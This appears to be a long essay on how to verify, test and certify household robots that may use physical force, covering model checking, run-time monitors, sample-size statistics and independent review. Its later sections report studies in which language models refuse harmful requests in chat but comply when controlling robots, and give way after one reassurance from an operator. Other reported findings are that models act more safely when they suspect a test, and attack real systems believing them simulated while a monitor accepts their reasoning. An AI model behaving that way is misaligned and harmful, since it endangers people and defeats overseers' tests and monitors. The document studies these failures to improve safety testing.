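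The remedies work best in combination. The proxies would set the most force the robot may use, and the model could lower that limit but never raise it. If the model classifies the blows as CPR, the robot doesn't push. If a visitor's enemy gets the model to classify him as dangerous, the robot still cannot push him, because he has not touched anyone. Some victims would get less help. A robot that saw a man bullying his mother into swallowing pills could call for help and warn him, but it could not take hold of his hand. The arrangement also still depends on AI, since a model has to detect the hand at the throat.

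Lawyers have begun to design systems that would connect such rules to the law. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering every AI agent, including drones and robots, to an identified legal person. Each agent would have a machine-readable legal document, and software would check the agent's actions against it as they happen. Some clauses would give the same answer every time, while others would need interpretation. The document could also apply the statutes and court decisions in force at the time of each act.

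Registering a protective machine would help more in identifying whom the paramedic should sue than in deciding whether the push was lawful. Deterministic clauses suit clear prohibitions. If Massachusetts had passed its 2023 bill against using robots to restrain people, an update could have disabled robots' ability to hold people throughout the state on the day the law took effect. It would be much harder to write an update for a ruling like the one in Wyoming, which made a rescuer's guilt depend on what she knew or should have known.

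## How could anyone check that a machine keeps to its limits?

A robot can hurt the paramedic either by breaking the sample specification or while obeying it. If it shoves him after the operator has canceled the alarm, the software that applies the rules is faulty. But if the robot mistakes first aid for a deadly assault, the specification allows the shove, even though it breaks his wrist.

Anyone checking the robot has to establish both that it follows its rules given its beliefs and that those beliefs are true. A "belief" is an entry in the software's memory, such as "attack 60% likely" or "target within reach". Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, argue that engineers can prove the first claim mathematically but not the second, because no model of the real world is exact. A proof can at least show that the machine never chooses an option it believes is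 dangerous. They add that we judge people in much the same way, by whether they considered what they knew and competently chose the safest course, but the law also requires a defender to take care in forming his belief.

### Proving that the robot follows its rules

Model checking is a way to prove that a machine keeps to its limits. An ordinary test runs a program a limited number of times, but a model checker works through every sequence of events the program could encounter and looks for one that violates a stated property. If it finds one, it returns that sequence so engineers can see what went wrong.

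In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied the method to a robot that tries to keep people from falling into a hole. Before each move, the robot predicts how every possible move would affect everyone nearby. In one version of the scoring, a safe outcome counts as 0, a collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10. If some moves are worse for people than others, the robot chooses the least harmful, even if that means bumping into someone. In earlier physical trials, other small robots stood in for the people. With one person in danger, the robot saved them every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

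For the proof, the researchers rebuilt the scene as a grid of 25 squares with the hole in the middle. At each step, each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards it. The model checker could not confirm that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. It did confirm a narrower property:

always: if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in

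This held for both people. Yet the researchers calculated that, in the same model, the second person had about a 72% chance of falling in. The two results are consistent because the robot had no safe path to her when she fell. A buyer who sees a similar guarantee for a protective robot should ask how often its conditions hold.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the decision-making component by itself. They gave it four possible actions and let each have any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. In every case, the component chose an action predicted to put a person in the hole only if all the other actions were predicted to do so too.

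The sample specification is simple enough for this treatment. The robot can be at any of six levels or doing nothing. The table divides the probability of an attack into six ranges, and the operator may have approved, canceled or not answered. With three yes-or-no facts, such as whether the target can reach the user, there are about a thousand combinations. One property to check would be:

always: if the robot starts to push, it has the operator's approval or believes that serious harm would come before she could answer

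A checker might find a run in which the operator approves a push, the target backs away, and the robot uses the same approval to push him again ten minutes later. A designer reading the table could easily miss that. Checking that the robot never pushes anyone for more than a minute in total would also reveal the missing limit on repeated pushes.

The proof does not cover a language model that interprets the scene. Fisher and colleagues recommend putting the important choices in a separate component with explicit beliefs and goals, because it is often hard to tell why a neural network acts as it does. In a protective robot, a small verified program could serve as Arkin's governor and allow or block each push that the language model proposes.

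Even that program can overlook problems. The robot in the grid evaluated only one action at a time, so it could move into a position from which every further action was bad. A protective robot with the same weakness might block a doorway and leave a frightened man no way out except through the user. In earlier work on autonomous vehicles, Fisher and Dennis had also proved that their software carried out a plan it had identified as unethical only if every available plan was unethical, and that it then chose the least unethical one. That exception is too permissive for limits on force. Doing nothing never violates the sample specification, so the robot should never have to choose between violations.

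### Stopping a forbidden action before it happens

A proof about a program does not protect anyone if a hacker replaces the program or the hardware corrupts its memory. Engineers therefore add a run-time monitor, which checks each command just before it reaches the motors. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of condition that a monitor can enforce. An invariant must hold at every moment, a guard must hold before a particular action begins, and an abort condition halts the robot at once. For a robot that holds an attacker's arm, the invariant could be a maximum force, the guard could be the operator's approval, and the abort condition could be contact with the neck.

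The monitor also needs a suitable response to a forbidden command. *Inspect Robots*, a testing framework by Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), lets a "guard" either reduce a command to a permitted value or reject it and end the trial. Reducing works for limits on quantity, such as speed, but not for limits on where the robot may touch someone, because a gentler push on the throat still touches the throat. These precautions already have practical value. Leet and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a robot directed by GPT-6 Astra damaged its own hardware through several unsafe actions, and the researchers eventually had to stop.

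A robot cannot always stop safely at once. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a mug, which may first need to find a surface to rest it on. If a protective robot freezes while gripping a man's arm, he remains trapped, but if it lets go, he may pick up the knife again. One answer is run-time assurance, which *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) defines as pairing a capable but uncertified controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. The simpler controller takes over when safety is at risk. Here it could open the hand slowly, move the robot between the two people and call the operator.

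A monitor that uses the same camera as the main software will often make the same mistakes. It can reliably enforce a limit on force, which the joint sensors measure directly, but not a ban on pushing paramedics, whom it has to recognize through the camera.

Hardware limits hold no matter what the software does. A maker can fit weak motors, padded surfaces, springs that open the hand when the power fails, a switch that physically disconnects the motors, and a clutch that slips under too much load. If the clutch slips at 70 newton-meters, an arm half a meter long can press with at most 140 newtons at the hand, which is the factory limit for steady pressure on the chest. But if the arm folds until the hand is a quarter of a meter from the joint, the same clutch allows 280 newtons. A clutch also doesn't stop a heavy arm that is already swinging, so the maker has to limit speed and weight too.

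Strict limits are easier to build into a robot whose only job is protection. A robot that also lifts an old man out of the bath needs far more strength than it should ever use on a visitor. Its maker could add a mechanical lock that allows full power only when someone has attached a lifting sling.

### How many encounters without a mistake are enough?

None of these methods can establish whether a man kneeling over the user is an attacker. Nobody can define an assault in terms of pixels precisely enough for a proof, so testers have to check the robot's judgments on real or realistic scenes. The number of scenes they need depends on how rare wrongful force is required to be.

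Let p be the probability that the robot wrongly uses force in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no wrongful force in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough encounters without wrongful force that a robot with rate p would have only a 5% chance of matching the record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

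The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. So

n ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Showing that the robot uses wrongful force less than once in a million encounters takes about three million representative encounters without an instance. One instance raises the total to about 4.7 million. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appear in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little unless investigators looked thoroughly.

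A single household robot with thirty encounters a day would need 274 years to reach three million encounters. Ten thousand robots would need ten days, so a large maker could reach that number. But with 100,000 robots in use, even a rate of one wrongful use of force per million encounters would mean about three every day.

Cars have a similar problem with rarer events. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability, which they thought could take existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers replies that developers already have some grounds for confidence, because they take many precautions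 before a car reaches the road. Counting those precautions as evidence is more realistic, but the contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on how much confidence was justified before the test driving.

Another difficulty is that a representative sample includes few rare situations. If one encounter in 100,000 involves emergency treatment, three million encounters include only about thirty such cases. A robot that shoved one paramedic in twenty would do so only about once in two million encounters, so it could meet the overall limit and still be dangerous to paramedics. A regulator would need a separate limit for medical emergencies. To show that the robot shoves fewer than one paramedic in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 medical scenes without a shove, and they would have to stage most of them. They would need similar tests with deaf visitors,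 people with dementia and children.

The rule also applies to missed attacks. If one encounter in 100,000 is an attack, three million encounters contain about thirty. A robot that recognized all thirty could still miss up to a tenth of attacks in the long run.

Limiting a robot's hardware can make testing more manageable. If a robot can only nudge people, a regulator might accept one wrongful use in 100,000 encounters, which would take 300,000 encounters to establish. If it can give an electric shock, the regulator might allow only one in 10 million, which would take 30 million encounters.

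### Simulation, staged trials and shadow operation

Simulation can produce millions of encounters cheaply, including stabbings that nobody could stage safely. But simulated people do only what programmers or other AI models make them do, so a simulation may leave out some of the ways a real paramedic would kneel. The grid model also shows how simplification distorts results. Its robot could cross the grid in a single step, and its probabilities differed greatly from the results of the physical trials. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models only in simulation, lists delays, several kinds of input and real-time feedback as factors that might change the models' behavior on a real robot.

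Staged trials use a real robot, a real room and people in protective clothing. They are the best way to test rare but foreseeable scenes, because real paramedics can bring their own bags and work as they normally do. But at a hundred trials a day, three million trials would take 82 years. Actors also can't actually choke anyone, and because they know they are safe, their faces and movements may differ from those of frightened people. A robot trained on many staged attacks might learn to recognize acting instead of real attacks.

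In shadow operation, the robot is placed in real homes and decides what it would do, but its software cannot carry out the decision. Reviewers then examine each case in which it would have used force. This gives the most representative evidence for the three million encounters without the risk that the robot will mistakenly hurt someone. The robot should still be able to call for help during the trial, because it would be indefensible for it to record a stabbing without alerting anyone.

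Shadow operation can test only the robot's first decision in an encounter. If the robot would have asked the paramedic what he was doing, nobody can know what he would have answered. A real warning might have calmed a quarrel or provoked a blow, and either would have changed what happened next. Reviewers will also miss attacks that the robot didn't notice unless they examine a sample of the encounters it didn't flag. That means watching visitors in other people's homes, which many visitors would refuse to accept.

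A maker could reduce these gaps by turning on one level at a time. The robot might give real warnings for six months while its pushes remain hypothetical, and then begin to block people with its body. Each stage would show how people respond to the robot before it can use more force.

### Harm without a fault

When the robot shoves the paramedic, no part is broken and the code has no bugs. Car engineers have a standard for this kind of failure, ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm caused when a working system is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor.

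ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. Designers look for "triggering conditions", features of a scene that expose a weakness in the system, such as low sun that blinds a camera. They then improve the system or restrict its use, test it under the known conditions and search for unknown ones. They aim to make known and unknown hazardous situations rare enough to accept, and to keep watching for new ones after the product goes on sale.

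This approach suits a protective robot. CPR is a triggering condition that its designers can know about in advance. They may not have thought of a neighbor who saves a choking user by grabbing him from behind and driving a fist into his belly. Staging an attack to make the robot hurt a neighbor is foreseeable misuse. Shadow operation could be used to search for unknown conditions. If 300,000 encounters in a row revealed no new kind of mistake, the rule of three would put the chance of meeting one below one in 100,000 per encounter.

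The standard would need changes because it was written for road vehicles, which are never supposed to hurt anyone, while a protective robot sometimes has to. Making wrongful force rarer may also leave more victims undefended. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so others would have to decide that, including the moral question of how much danger strangers should bear for the user's sake.

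### Do robots behave as they did in tests?

The easiest test is to ask a language model what a robot should do. Two studies from late 2026 found that the answers can be poor predictors of what the same model does when it controls a robot.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 19% when they controlled a simulated robot by directing its grippers. Six of the models then controlled a physical robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none on the physical robot. In this test, simulation was therefore a much better guide to physical behavior than conversation was. The gap between simulation and reality was wider when the models controlled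 individual joints, with refusal rates of 31% in simulation and 41% on the physical robot.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models with harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as pouring leftovers into a beaker where bleach would meet acid. The overall rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in conversation to 47% when the models controlled a simulated robot arm. The increase came from the three models with downloadable weights, one of which, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable rise. Because the increase varies by model, a certifier cannot apply the same correction to every model's conversation results and has to test each model in the robot.

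Ignorance explains only some of these failures, since the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead in 73% of the unsafe episodes. Models that first refused also gave way to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling the robot as in conversation, usually after one reassurance that contained no new information. An attacker could offer the same kind of reassurance ("She's fine, we're only playing"). The GPT models never gave way in 1,131 episodes. By the rule of three, this means only that their rate is probably below about one in 380, and the true uncertainty is greater because the episodes came from eleven tasks. The same models' caution also left between a fifth and just over a quarter of the harmless robot-control tasks unfinished.

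Sun and colleagues also found that only 12 of 214 refusals on the physical robot came in the middle of a task, which suggests that models check for danger at the start and seldom check again. A protective robot that did this might correctly grab an attacker but then fail to step down because it didn't detect that he had let go of his victim. Neither study included a person under attack, so they are evidence about how to test a protective robot, not about how well one would perform.

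Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. In Alt's study, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning treated the situation as a possible test, and in 39% of the others. A robot that recognizes the laboratory could appear safer there than it would be in actual use.

Mistaking reality for a simulation is the opposite error, and a more alarming one. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) examined cases in which models whose instructions described a simulated exercise took harmful actions against real computer systems. The models tended to discount signs that their surroundings were real, although one recognized its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise allowed this. Anthropic had not foreseen this behavior from its checks before release, partly because it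 had never tested an exercise with mixed signals about what was real. Newer models did better in a reconstruction but still sometimes took harmful actions. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Developers also train robots in simulation, and a robot that mistook a living person for a simulated one could injure him without hesitation.

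Testers can check for this weakness by rerunning the same scene and changing only the clues about whether it is real. A safe robot would use no more force when the clues suggest the people are simulated. Anthropic also found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When the company showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions instead of 1%. A robot's monitor should likewise judge the arm's planned action without reading the model's reasoning.

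### Checking after the robot has used force

Some mistakes will appear only after people start living with these robots, so every use of force needs a record. Leet and colleagues' trial records are a useful model. They contain each trial's setup, everything the software received from the sensors, every action it chose and the reason the trial ended. Analysis tools can read a record but not change it. A household robot should also save its probability estimates, the rules it checked, the operator's messages, the force it applied and its software version. A copy should be stored where neither the owner nor the maker can alter it, since each may be liable for any injury.

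The log can show which of the two claims failed. If the robot pushed someone without approval and recorded no imminent harm, it broke its rules, and every robot with the same software might do the same. If it recorded a paramedic's work as a deadly assault, it followed its rules but misperceived the scene. The model's explanation is weaker evidence than the sensor data, because language models do not always report what led them to act.

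Isaacs and colleagues proposed an independent public review after each use of force by a police robot, and private robots need one at least as much. The workload would be manageable. If 100,000 robots had three million encounters a day and one in 100,000 was an attack, reviewers would have about thirty real attacks and perhaps three wrongful uses of force to examine daily. They should also look at a sample of commands that the monitors blocked, which can reveal a dangerous tendency before anyone gets hurt. Because the maker's own account is not enough, reviewers would need access similar to what Anthropic agreed to give METR, a research organization it engaged to investigate its incidents. Anthropic agreed to provide records from outside the period in question and to let employees share confidential information.

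A regulator should decide in advance how many mistakes will trigger a recall. A trial in 1,000 homes would produce about 900,000 encounters a month. If the robots met the limit of one wrongful use in a million encounters, four or more in a month would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so a fourth wrongful use in a month should lead to suspension of their use of force. The maker could do this within hours by switching off the higher levels remotely while leaving the robot able to call for help. Blycha and colleagues' proposed registry includes a similar "legal kill switch" that would withdraw an AI agent's authority to act.

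After repairing the software, engineers can rerun the proof of the decision rules automatically, and they don't need to retest the clutch in the arm, which has not changed. But if the repair alters how the robot interprets scenes, earlier encounters no longer count in full as evidence, and a maker that updates its model every month may never collect three million encounters with the same version. The maker should leave the part that recognizes attacks unchanged for long periods, even if it keeps improving the rest of the robot.

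### Who would certify it?

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations. These bodies rely on written standards, most of which, the researchers found, said little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty. The 2014 standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, covers machines that serve, assist or carry people. There is no established scheme for certifying that a household robot uses force only when it should.

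Researchers have called for independent safety certification of robots run by language models, similar to the standards in aviation or medicine, as King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports. According to Lindahl (2025), several of the models in their study rated a plan for a robot to threaten office staff with a knife as acceptable or at least workable. Those models are old by now, but the case for an outside check doesn't depend on them, because a maker that tests its own robot has a financial reason to stop testing once the results are good.

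No existing kind of organization has all the necessary skills. Product-testing laboratories can measure force and check that the power switch works, and specialists in formal verification can examine the proof. Deciding which scenes to test and how many mistakes to allow calls for paramedics, disabled people, police trainers, lawyers and a public authority accountable for the result. The certifier would also have to keep many of its scenes secret, because makers can tune a robot to a published test without making it safer. Alt warns that good scores on his benchmark do not certify a model as safe, and he is building a hidden set of tasks for this reason.

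A certificate should cover one version of the software in one type of robot and list the levels of force that the evidence supports. A robot could then get approval to warn people and stand in their way years before it got approval to push them.
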